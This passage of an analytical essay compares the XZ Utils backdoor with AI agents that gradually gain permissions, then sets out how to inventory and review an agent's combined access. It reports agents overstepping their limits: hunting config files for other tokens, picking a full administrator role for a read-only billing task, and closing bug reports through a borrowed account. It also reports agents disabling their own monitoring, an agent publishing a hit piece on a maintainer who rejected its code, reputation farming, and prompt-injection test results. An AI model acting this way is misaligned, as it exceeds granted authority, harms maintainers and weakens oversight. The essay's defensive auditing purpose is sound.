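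The participants were volunteers who reported on their own behavior, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share of people who have grown careless is higher. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants to give the same answer in future.

Both descriptions probably fit many of the same people. A developer can watch an important task closely and approve permissions for a dull one with little thought. In the survey, 70.1 percent of respondents said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. But careful and careless supervisors can end up with identical settings files, because interrupting an agent stops its current work without removing any rules. If a developer permanently approves a command while watching closely, the agent can still use it months later in a session that nobody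 is watching.

### Permissions that arrive by other routes

Connectors, which link an agent to an outside service such as a mailbox or a database, can give it many tools at once. In Claude Code, a single rule can allow every tool that a connected server provides. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot offers three settings for each connector permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only ways to prevent this were to block the tool or disconnect it.

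A grant can also come from a colleague. Teams can store Claude Code's settings with the project's code, so that everyone on the project gets the same allow rules. Before the rules take effect, each developer sees a dialog that lists them and has to confirm that they trust the folder. A new developer who wants to start work may well accept rules that colleagues added for their own convenience over the previous two years.

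When an agent asks for a missing token, the user may hand over any token that works, regardless of how much access it gives. Agents also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic's account of building automatic mode describes an internal case in which an agent hit an access error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, searched configuration files and stored settings for other tokens. Any it found could have been intended for a different task. Automatic mode's classifier is designed to block such searches. A list of the permissions people have knowingly granted would omit these tokens, even though the agent might be able to use them.

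In another internal case, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. According to Anthropic, automatic mode caught the mismatch before anyone received the access. In each internal case Anthropic describes, Claude then either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude picked that role or who was to receive it. Claude could have picked it without wanting power, since an administrator role would have let its holder read the bills. But it would also have let them change or delete almost anything in the account. Because the request included the words "read-only" and "billing", the excess was easier to spot than it would have been with a vaguer request, such as one to get the cost report working.

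An agent that inherits its user's permissions can gain new ones without asking, whenever the user's account gains access to something new. GitHub warns that a shell command run by Copilot CLI can do anything the user's account can do, including installing packages, deleting files and pushing code. Someone who gives a developer access to a production server probably doesn't consider that the developer's agent may gain access too.

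Sub-agents make permissions harder to control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for "privilege attenuation", meaning that permissions should narrow each time an agent passes a task on, and for organizations to check the combined effect of large numbers of individual grants. Neither happens automatically. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorized, whatever the user said. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still possible to tell that the agent chose it. Human supervisors have a harder time, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of sub-agents' work and instructions that "you can't really perceive that".

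### An example: eight grants in six months

In this invented example, a small company publishes a software library that its customers build into their own products. It starts using a coding agent in January, and by the end of June the agent has received eight grants of permission from five people.

| Grant | Month | What the agent may do | Who approved it | The approver's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
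| 1 | January | Read the repository | A developer | The agent can't answer questions about code it can't see |
| 2 | January | Run tests | The same developer | The prompt appeared twenty times a day, and the answer was always yes |
| 3 | February | Open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) | The team lead | A colleague still has to read and merge each one |
| 4 | March | Merge dependency updates once tests pass | The team lead | Dozens of small updates were waiting, some with security fixes, and nobody had time for them |
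| 5 | April | Edit test and build settings | The developer | An update broke the build on a Friday afternoon, and the agent had a fix ready |
| 6 | April | Read deployment logs | An operations engineer | The agent was diagnosing crashes from secondhand descriptions, and reading logs changes nothing |
| 7 | May | Answer bug reports | The support manager | Customers were waiting a week for a first reply |
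| 8 | June | Publish releases | The release manager | She was going on leave, and the agent already prepared everything except the last step |

The grants take different forms. The second is an allow rule that the developer saved from a prompt, the sixth is a token from the company's hosting service, and the eighth is a role on the site where customers download the library. All eight are standing grants. The fifth was no longer needed once the build worked again, and the eighth will no longer be needed when the release manager returns, but nobody has put either date in a calendar.

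OpenAI's account of how it uses Codex internally includes some of its standing rules, each with a written justification much like these. One rule lets the agent view and list pull requests because this is "read-only GitHub PR inspection". Another lets it read the status and logs of the company's server clusters, much like the sixth grant. These justifications help a later auditor understand what a rule was meant to allow, but they don't record which task required the rule or when that task ended.

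Several of the eight powers are deliberately modeled on ones that Jia Tan held in XZ Utils, so the resemblance is not evidence that real agents collect permissions in this order. The example also assumes that the agent did good work throughout and that every approver was reasonably careful. For instance, the team lead relied on the tests when approving the fourth grant, and at that time the agent couldn't change the settings that control them. Each approver considered one request, and none of them considered what the eight grants allow together. The company has no list of all eight grants, because the allow rule is in a file on the developer's laptop and the others are spread across the services that issued them.

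## How far the XZ case predicts what happens with AI agents

The history of XZ Utils is useful as a precedent only if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Four seem fair:

1. An agent's access grows the longer it works for a project or a company.
2. People check the agent less carefully as its good record gets longer.
3. Nobody reviews everything the agent can do in total.
4. If the agent does harm, the harm follows one decisive grant, just as the backdoor followed Jia Tan's permission to build release archives.

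Two kinds of agent need separate tests. Some approach a project from outside, as Jia Tan did, and have to persuade its maintainers to accept their work. Others are in-house tools, like the invented agent with eight grants, and get new permissions from their owner.

### Three agents from outside

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with at least six merged pull requests in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents, and offered to work on other important projects. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Kai Gritun had sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories in two weeks. Socket, the developer security company where Lawson works, regards this as "reputation farming" and warns that it could prepare the way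 for attacks on important software.

That is barely more than one pull request per repository, whereas Jia Tan stayed with one small project for more than two years. A maintainer who accepts a single good patch has learned little about the sender and has no reason yet to grant any permissions. But a contributor can also use merged patches as references, and Kai Gritun was already citing the OpenClaw ones to a stranger.

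The same month, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the request, which was clearly AI-generated. According to Willison (2026), the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, linked to it in the discussion, and later published an apology. Shambaugh described the episode as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

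The agent's degree of autonomy is uncertain. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh relays an anonymous message from the operator, who called the agent a social experiment and said they supervised it mostly with replies of five to ten words and hadn't read the attack before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

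The attack somewhat resembles the complaints that Kumar and Ens sent to Collin, but it was much cruder. Kumar and Ens looked like ordinary users who wanted faster progress, while the attack came openly from the agent whose code Shambaugh had refused. The attack doesn't seem to have gained the agent anything. The account went inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

The incident at Fedora, a Linux distribution, looks more like XZ. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of Fedora's testing team wrote to the project's mailing lists about a contributor's account that an AI agent seemed to be operating. The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others with unhelpful or doubtful explanations. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a news report, the contributor had been active in the bug tracker since at least 2016. The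 first suspicious action Williamson found was from 7 April.

The contributor replied that someone had stolen the account's credentials. Williamson had doubts, because the replies didn't read like the contributor's earlier emails and the GitHub account they identified as genuine was an hour old. He considered three explanations: the contributor had regained control of the account after a theft, had been running the agent all along, or was still locked out while an attacker wrote the emails. He couldn't tell which was right, and the motive was still unknown in June. He had found nothing that looked outright malicious.

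The agent sent its code from other accounts. It used one to propose a change to Anaconda, the installer that Fedora and several other distributions use. The change was wrong, and when the developers objected, the agent answered with generated arguments until a maintainer gave in and merged it. Developers later reverted the patches, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. The agent used a second account to send a pull request to a component that handles administrator privileges on the LXQt desktop.

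Martin Kolman, who works on the Anaconda installer, wrote that the team had first taken the sender for a keen newcomer, so the contributor's ten years of history probably didn't get the bad change into Anaconda. But in the bug tracker, the old account's group memberships let the agent reassign and close reports until Kevin Fenzi removed the account from those groups. Kolman added that the preparation for an attack like the one on XZ could look very similar to this incident.

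### Access and length of service

For in-house agents, the figures on saved rules and automatic approval broadly fit the prediction that access grows over time. But they describe users rather than agents, so they don't show how one agent's permissions change from month to month. Some of the gains in these figures are also very sudden. A developer can give a new agent more access on its first day than it will ever need, whereas Jia Tan took fourteen months to get direct commit access.

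Outside agents face more resistance, and some projects give them no way to earn greater responsibility. *You can contribute if you* (2026) examines open-source projects' reasons for their AI policies. Of the projects that prohibit AI-mediated contributions, 15 (36 percent) cite community trust and culture. They argue that a maintainer who reviews such work is checking a model's output rather than getting to know a developer. Contributors who can't explain their code also can't learn from feedback, so nobody can safely give them a bigger role. The team behind the Zig programming language objects that time spent on these reviews doesn't bring in "new, confident, trustworthy contributors".

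A ban works only if maintainers recognize the agent, and the Anaconda developers at first did not. An agent can also benefit from the standing of the person who runs it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compares core developers, who have an established place in a project, with peripheral ones. Both groups had similar numbers of agent-written pull requests accepted, but the core developers' requests entered the main branch at a much higher rate. This may reflect favoritism, or core developers may choose better tasks or check the agent's work more thoroughly. Either way, an agent that works through a trusted person's account doesn't need a long history in the project itself.

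### Scrutiny and the length of the record

Collin only partly fits the prediction that people check a contributor's work less as their track record grows, because he still checked some archives after Jia Tan took over building them.

For in-house agents, there is experimental evidence that people check less carefully as a single session goes on. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did nothing. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous prompt came early in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

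The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. The decline also looks more like fatigue or habit than trust earned over months. But Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests a slower decline as well, since a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, which partly explains the high approval rate. But the contrast suggests that the same people can still be critical when asked about something they have an opinion on.

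AI agents seem to get less human oversight on complex tasks than on simple ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's findings on tool calls made through its public API. Some human oversight was involved in 87 percent of calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent of calls for complex tasks.

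With outside agents, a longer record sometimes led to closer scrutiny. The Anaconda developers became suspicious as the odd replies accumulated, and Williamson then reviewed the account's bug tracker activity for the whole year. The maintainer who merged the bad change seems to have been worn down rather than persuaded. Other maintainers may be vulnerable in the same way. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers who were already struggling with security reports and now receive a flood of AI-written ones that lack specific details.

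In the XZ case, Collin had good reasons to think well of Jia Tan's work, but a tired reviewer may approve an agent's request without having formed any view of the agent. If exhaustion is the main reason scrutiny falls, it can fall in the first week, long before the agent has much of a record.

### Combined access without a reviewer

Nobody in the XZ project was responsible for reviewing Jia Tan's permissions as a whole. Organizations with in-house agents could do better, because they own both the agent and most of the services it uses. There is little direct evidence on how many do. Scattered permissions, like those in the invented example, are easy to miss.

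OpenAI had a related problem with a model's actions rather than the permissions it was granted. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. In one example, OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company responded by monitoring whole sequences. A company that finds this weakness in how it approves actions has good reason to look for it in how it approves permissions.

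Outside agents are even harder to review, because no single project's maintainers see all of an agent's activity. If Kai Gritun sends one patch to each of 95 repositories, the typical maintainer sees one patch. Williamson had to follow the Fedora agent by hand across the bug tracker, several GitHub accounts and another project's site. After GitHub disabled one of the accounts, its past comments appeared under the placeholder name "ghost", which made a full history difficult or impossible to reconstruct. As far as is known, the agent didn't hold important permissions in several projects at once.

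### The delay before any harm

More than nine months passed between Jia Tan's first release archives and the first backdoored one, so anyone reviewing permissions had plenty of time to notice that Jia Tan had both commit access and release authority.

The outside agents of 2026 don't follow this pattern. In the matplotlib dispute, the agent attacked a person's reputation after a refusal. In Fedora, the agent disrupted the bug tracker with permissions the account already had. It didn't need any granted permissions to get bad code into Anaconda, because a maintainer merged the code.

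For in-house agents, the prediction is partly true by definition, since an agent can't misuse a permission before it has it. The time between receiving a permission and misusing it matters more. An attacker waiting for the right moment may leave months for an audit, but an agent that makes mistakes can do damage within minutes. In the billing case at Anthropic, Claude chose a full administrator role for a read-only job. A review at the end of the quarter would have been far too late to prevent immediate misuse, so the grant had to be stopped when Claude proposed it.

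### Overworked approvers and good records

The best argument for the precedent is the limited attention of the people who approve access. Collin had little time and nobody to share the work with. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on an industry meeting about software supply chains, attributes the attacker's success to the library having only one main maintainer. A developer running six agents is in a different position but may have just as little attention for each request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the "span of control" from management research, meaning the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. According to the paper, the number of agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue depends on the task.

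Collin also had a good record to go on. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) points out that most of Jia Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the source code. The record was therefore fairly good evidence of Jia Tan's ability to write patches, but much weaker evidence of what Jia Tan would do with the power to release software alone. Participants at the industry meeting noted that one can infer the intent of a change only from its outcome, so a long run of harmless changes can't prove good intent.

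The same problem arises when an agent has good intentions, or none. A hundred correct bug fixes are decent evidence that it will fix the next similar bug, but they show little about whether it will recognize that a release should wait because a customer is in the middle of a migration. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for "trust calibration", which means matching trust to actual capabilities. A release manager who goes by the number of successful bug fixes is measuring a real capability, but not the one needed to decide when to release.

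Finally, sensible approvers can still let an agent gain too many permissions if nobody considers its requests together. Better judgment about each request would then help less than one might hope.

### Intent, and how harm can happen without it

The most obvious objection to this comparison is that XZ had a deliberate attacker. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a similar meeting for government, describes years spent gaining trust and a pressure campaign. A coding agent that asks to run tests usually has no comparable plan. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it also cites experiments in which models tailored their behavior to evaluations and detected that they were being tested.

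This objection weakens the precedent. An attacker has a reason to behave well until they have enough access, whereas an agent without a plan can make mistakes at any time. Many of these mistakes will be visible early, while the agent can still do little, and the owner may then decide not to give it more access. An honest agent's record is therefore more informative than Jia Tan's was.

But accumulated permissions also make ordinary failures worse. An agent may be wrong, as the Fedora agent was about Anaconda, and a wrong fix does more damage if the agent can also merge and release it. An agent may also misread a request. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

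An outsider may also take over an agent that has behaved well for months. One method is prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 such scenarios, ten times each, in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its automatic review, 5.83 percent succeeded. OpenAI has since updated that review.

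These results suggest that good defenses can make takeovers rare, at least for the kinds of attacks tested, but the defenses don't limit what an attacker can do after a takeover. The attacker gets all of the agent's access, including any permission it received for a job in March and hasn't used since. Stolen credentials lead to the same result, and if the Fedora contributor's account of the theft is true, that is how the agent got those group memberships.

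### Logs, revocation and the choice of case

A second objection is that an agent's permissions are settings that its owner can usually list, log and switch off, whereas trust in a human colleague is vague and personal. This objection has some merit, but many of Jia Tan's permissions were settings too, and Collin could have gone back to building the archives himself at any time. He had no scheduled time to reconsider and, until the backdoor was discovered, no obvious reason to.

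Fogel's warning about revoking a volunteer's commit access doesn't apply to agents, because an owner can withdraw an agent's release role and restore it days later without insulting anyone. That removes one of the main reasons people leave old permissions in place, although it doesn't help with permissions they have forgotten.

Software can also do some of the checking. Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment, and that rate didn't fall in longer sessions. This is a serious reason to doubt that scrutiny of agents must decline as it did with human approvers. But automatic mode only checks single actions, so someone still has to decide whether the agent should keep its saved permissions.

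The hardest objection to answer is that XZ is one case, and people study it because it went so badly. Most contributors who gain commit access are honest. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes backdoors in open-source code as relatively uncommon, though reports have continued over the years. In two of its examples, attackers infected the official release packages of the file-transfer servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD. An attacker who can tamper with a package directly may not need years of useful contributions first.

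One case can't show how often gradual trust leads to harm, with people or with agents. Treating every long-serving contributor as a possible Jia Tan will raise many false alarms. The case is better evidence of what someone can do with a given set of permissions. Jia Tan could commit code and publish releases without a second person's involvement. That access would have been just as risky for users if Jia Tan had been honest but had lost a laptop with the credentials on it.

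### Model updates and copies

A track record is useful evidence only if whoever built it stays roughly the same. More than one person may have operated the Jia Tan account, but the model behind an AI agent routinely changes while the name stays the same. The operator in the matplotlib dispute switched between several models from several providers under a single persona. Someone who had studied the agent's earlier pull requests would have been judging a mixture of models, and the next pull request might have come from a model that wrote none of them.

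An ordinary model update has the same effect in a milder form. A Claude Code allow rule specifies commands, not the model that may run them, so a rule that people approved after watching the old model can remain in force when a new one takes over. The new model will often be better, and improvement alone is not a cause for alarm. But a model that completes more tasks may also try approaches the old one never tried, and some of those may use permissions that had been harmless only because nothing used them.

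*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when the model behind a stable agent changes version, the earlier evidence about the agent should no longer count and new tests should be required. The paper is about networks in which agents advertise their abilities to each other, and it says that no current protocol can detect such a change. Retesting after every minor update and for every permission would take a lot of work. The rule seems more reasonable for permissions such as publishing releases or moving money, where an owner could test the new model before it inherits the permission.

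Agents can also escape a bad record more easily than people can. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which an agent's standing depends on its recent feedback and the depth of its history. An agent that misbehaves and keeps its identity gets worse feedback but retains much of that depth. If it returns under a new identity, it loses both. That loss deters an agent only where a long history is valuable, and an agent trying to get one patch merged into each of 95 projects may not need much history in any of them.

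Copies create a different problem, because an organization can run fifty copies of an agent under one approval, whereas a human committer has limited hours in the day. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units and run one process at a time. It produces two successors, and a reviewer finds that each stays within the original limits. If each inherits the original grant, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes at once. The successors may also divide the agent's abilities, so that one reads sensitive data and the other sends data outside.

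Zhu and Wang propose dividing the original agent's remaining allowance among its successors instead of copying it. The old agent loses its authority the moment the new ones receive theirs. Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't bring back money the agent has spent or permissions that someone has since revoked. They prove that these rules keep the total within its limits, provided that every protected action passes through a checkpoint outside the agents' control. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that can bypass the checkpoint. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases.

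Copies do help an auditor in one way, by producing evidence quickly. Fifty copies doing the same job for a week may reveal a fault that a single agent would take a year to show. But the copies are likely to make similar mistakes, so fifty good records are weaker evidence than the records of fifty independent people. A flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances could affect all the copies on the same day.

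### Where the precedent fits

The XZ precedent fits in-house agents better than outside ones, even though Jia Tan came from outside. In-house agents tend to gain access over time, although an owner can also grant too much at once. People come to check their requests less carefully, but the best evidence suggests that the cause is repetition and fatigue rather than admiration for a good record. Many owners probably never review an agent's total access because the grants are so widely scattered, but this is not an established fact about most organizations. XZ is a poor guide to timing, since a mistaken or hijacked agent might do harm immediately after the decisive grant, or on its first day if it starts with a broad permission.

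For agents that approach projects from outside, the lack of an overall review is the only similarity to the XZ case that clearly holds so far. Kai Gritun and the matplotlib agent did not go from submitting patches to having release authority in any known project, and the Fedora agent apparently relied on someone else's standing in the bug tracker. All three cases are from 2026, and none had lasted more than a few months when people noticed it. After a similar length of time, Jia Tan had sent a few harmless patches and had no permissions either.

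## Step one: list everything the agent can do

Nobody can review an agent's access as a whole until someone has written it down in one place. The permissions are so scattered that an auditor has to build the list by hand, at least the first time, and much of the work is finding powers that people at the company don't think of as permissions.

### What to record for each permission

Each entry should record what the permission allows, where it is held, who granted it, when, for which task, and who can withdraw it. In the invented company with eight grants, the entry for log access might record that the agent can read every service's deployment logs through a token from the hosting company, that an operations engineer granted it in April to diagnose crashes, and that any administrator of the hosting account can cancel it. Someone who wasn't there in April can then ask whether the crashes have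 stopped and, if so, whether the agent still needs the access.

An allow rule in Claude Code comes with only the first two of these facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, settings files use a strict format that doesn't allow comments, so a user can't note the reason next to the rule. If the team keeps the file with the project's code, the version history shows who added a rule and when. But the file that holds a user's don't-ask-again answers normally stays out of version control, so the auditor has to ask the developer, who may not remember. An organization can avoid this problem for future rules by having Claude Code run a small logging program whenever a settings file changes.

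Auditors should test who can withdraw each permission. Claude Code combines the allow rules from all its settings files, so a developer can't cancel a colleague's shared rule just by leaving it out of their own file. The developer has to edit the shared file or add a rule that denies the command. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that stopping a task may not cancel a token that another service already has. A token's entry in the list should therefore name someone who can cancel it at the service that issued it.

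For each agent, OpenAI recommends recording an accountable owner, a business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Surapani and colleagues would add the model, its memory, the sources it retrieves information from, and any right to create sub-agents. These details make a good first page, but they describe only the agent's current state. To see how its access grew, an auditor also needs to know when each permission was granted and for what task.

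Dutta (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, calls the lack of such a record "capability opacity" and proposes a standard format, modeled on the component lists that software companies already publish. By Dutta's scoring, the new format covers 14 of 16 kinds of information about an agent's abilities, while existing formats cover at most two. Dutta also chose the 16 kinds, so the new format was likely to do well. Still, an auditor clearly can't tell from a list of software components whether an agent can send money.

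### Where to look

The auditor must first find out which agents exist. In a survey funded by the agent security company Token Security, the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals where unregistered agents turn up. The most common answers were internal scripts and automation (51 percent) and platforms where staff build their own assistants (47 percent). Abandoned trials are also worth checking, because their credentials may still work. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy paperwork makes people run agents in secret, so registering one should be quick.

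Each agent's allow rules are a sensible place to start. Claude Code reads them from four kinds of settings file: the user's file for every project on the machine, the file a team shares through the repository, the user's personal file for a single project, and the organization's file. An auditor who reads only the shared file may miss a personal rule that allows everything Python can do. The /permissions command lists every rule with the file it came from, according to Anthropic, but someone has to run it in each project on each developer's machine. They should also check subfolders, because older versions saved personal rules in whichever folder the user started from, and the current version still applies any it finds there.

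An entry such as "can delete any file in the developer's home folder" is more useful than "has shell access", because a tool's name reveals little about what it allows. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents and found that a single tool for running commands could reach files, databases, version control, network services and infrastructure. An agent with two tools may therefore have more access than one with twenty. A short allow rule, such as one for Python, can be just as misleading as a tool's name.

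Tokens and cloud roles are easiest to list from the services that issued them, because a service can usually show what each token permits even if nobody remembers where it was copied. The auditor should also look for credentials that the agent wasn't given but could get, like the tokens that Anthropic's agent searched for after an access error.

Connectors can change after the audit. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) studied agent configurations in public GitHub repositories. Of those with connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, 24.5 percent had at least one connector entry that didn't fix the version. The list should therefore give each connector's version and the tools it had on the day of the audit.

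If an agent runs under a person's account, the entry for inherited permissions has to cover everything that account can do, which often includes access that nobody gave the person individually. In a survey by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, 41 percent of organizations left some SharePoint sites open to all staff, and 33 percent had files shared with "Everyone". *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports these figures and a warning from Syskit's chief executive that AI tools can now bring up files that someone shared widely years ago.

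Sub-agents need their own entries. In Claude Code, the built-in ones inherit the main conversation's permission rules, and sub-agents generally inherit its tools except for a few that the program removes. Anthropic notes that sub-agents running in the background keep every connector tool. The safest approach is to assume that a sub-agent can do nearly everything the main agent can, then check its definition for restrictions, added connectors, or a different permission mode. A user can also define a sub-agent on the command line for one session, which leaves no definition file to find later.

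Finally, the auditor should look for any power to change the agent's own settings. Claude Code normally asks before writing to the folder that holds its project settings, except in bypass mode and some planning sessions. It applies most rule changes without a restart, so an agent that can edit the settings files can in effect grant itself permissions. The same part of the list should include any right to give others access, such as inviting people to a repository, issuing tokens or approving access requests.

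### Powers that no role list shows

A list of GitHub roles would have shown that Jia Tan could change the XZ Utils code. To find several of Jia Tan's other powers, an auditor would also have had to check Collin's mail forwarding, Google's records, the settings for the project's web address, and the keys that distributors trusted.

| Power in XZ Utils | What the role list would have missed | A similar power for an agent |
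|---|---|---|
| Bug-report address | Jia Tan received a copy of each report | The agent receives the alerts about its own work |
| Contact for Google's fuzzing service | Jia Tan received reports of possible security holes | The agent sorts security reports before a person reads them |
| Website | The official address led to pages Jia Tan could edit | The agent edits the installation instructions customers follow |
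| Release signature | Distributors accepted archives that Jia Tan had signed | Customers' systems install whatever the agent signs |

The role list might have included the repository behind the website, but not the fact that the project's official address pointed to it, which gave the pages their authority.

An agent that receives the alerts about its own work can close them. Even if it isn't trying to hide anything, it may mistake a serious complaint for a duplicate, and nobody will correct the mistake if no person sees the complaint. The invented company's agent gained this power in May, when the support manager let it answer bug reports, some of which would concern updates it had merged itself. An agent may also write the summary a manager reads before approving its next request, which gives it some influence over its own permissions.

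Most of these powers don't appear in any permission setting, so the auditor has to talk to people and follow the work. For example, the auditor can go through a recent release and ask at each stage who would have noticed a mistake and how they would have heard about it. If they would have heard only through the agent, its control over that information belongs on the list. The auditor can also ask customers and partners which signatures, accounts and addresses they accept without further checks, since they may be the only ones who know.

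### Reading the settings and reading the logs

An auditor can build the list from configuration, which shows what the agent is allowed to do, or from logs, which show what it has done. Configuration covers every permission someone wrote down, including those the agent has never used, but it won't show that a manager always accepts the agent's summaries. Logs may reveal a token nobody had listed, or a mailbox that turns out to receive security alerts. But they won't show a permission the agent has never tried to use, such as the ability to delete a production database.

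Even written rules are easy to misread. Kapner and colleagues found configuration problems in 15.4 percent of 2,660 agent setups, using an automatic scanner and several further checks. The scanner misjudged one documented exception to a permission rule, and the mechanical check on its results missed the mistake because it contained the same error. They recommend checks that match the product's version, since the same configuration line can have a different effect after an update. They didn't measure what the agents did with these settings.

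The agent's configuration is a better starting point than its logs, because the list should include permissions the agent has never used. Logs can then expose gaps, since any logged action without a matching entry means the list is incomplete. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) automates part of this comparison for OpenClaw by building a graph that links the agent's recorded behavior to the capabilities it used. A company without such a tool can compare a week of logs with the list by hand. It may need several kinds of log because, according to OpenAI, an access gateway's logs show which action the agent attempted and with what authority, while the agent's runtime can often show why.

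### How many organizations have a list

About half of organizations seem to have a usable list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity management for agents, helped pay for the survey and helped with the questions. Only 21 percent of organizations kept a real-time registry. According to the Alliance's fuller breakdown, another 32 percent had records that weren't real-time, and 32 percent planned to build a registry within a year. The rest had none or weren't sure.

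*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 47 percent of 202 technology and security leaders lacked a reliable inventory. The figures come from a study by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Just over 46 percent couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, so many would also struggle to check the list against logs. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey by the identity software company Okta, 47 percent of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents.

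People tend to be more confident about what their agents can access than their records justify. In Syskit's survey of 327 decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees, 91 percent were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but only 22 percent had a formal policy on what agents may access. When asked how quickly they could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor, 4 percent said within an hour and 55 percent said a day or longer. An hour is a tight deadline, and the question covered data access in general, not just access by agents. Still, a company that needs days to report on what its people can access is unlikely to be faster with its agents.

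In the January 2026 survey that Token Security paid for, 68 percent of respondents were highly confident in their view of their agents, yet 82 percent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Finding an unknown agent can also mean that the search is working, although 41 percent said they had found unknown agents more than once.

All these sponsors sell products for the problem they asked about, and people who are worried about it may be more likely to respond, so the broad agreement between the surveys is more reliable than the exact percentages. The surveys also asked only about lists of agents or general access reports. An inventory that shows who approved each permission and for what task is harder to make, so probably well below half of organizations could produce one.

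### Signs of a bad inventory

Shared accounts are the easiest warning sign to spot. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 professionals funded by Aembit, another identity company, found that 43 percent of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31 percent let agents run under human identities. If three agents and a nightly backup use the same account, the inventory can list what the account may do but not which agent or job needs each permission. Nobody will want to remove a permission, for fear of breaking the backup.

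Some grants have no owner because the person who approved them has left or the team no longer exists. Respondents to the Aembit survey disagreed about who leads on agents' identity and access: 28 percent said security, 21 percent said development and 19 percent said IT. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says in Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, "If you can't name who owns an agent, it shouldn't be in production." The same rule would be reasonable for a single permission that can publish software or move money, but excessive for permission to read a public repository.

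A permission with no recorded task is harder to deal with, because nobody can tell whether a task is finished without knowing what it was. If the auditor can't find out what the task was, the entry should say "unknown", because the next reviewer might mistake a plausible guess for a real reason to keep the permission.

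## Step two: review the permissions in combination

Every approver in the invented company had a decent reason for saying yes, so an auditor who reviewed the eight grants one at a time would probably approve them all again. With the full list from step one, the auditor can instead look at what the grants allow together, regardless of whether each was sensible when given.

### The test

The company needs a list of permission combinations that no holder may have. Each combination is a small set, such as adding suppliers, entering bills and releasing payments in the sports club. The audit fails if the agent has every permission in any one combination, and otherwise passes.

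A new grant can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so the company needs to repeat the test only when the agent gains a power or H changes. When the agent gains a power, the company can skip every combination that doesn't include it. If H already forbids a pair, the company doesn't need to list larger combinations that include that pair.

G should contain the powers on the list from step one, including any that the agent wasn't given but could get. For example, if the agent can read a token for publishing releases, publishing belongs in G.

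### Working through the eight grants

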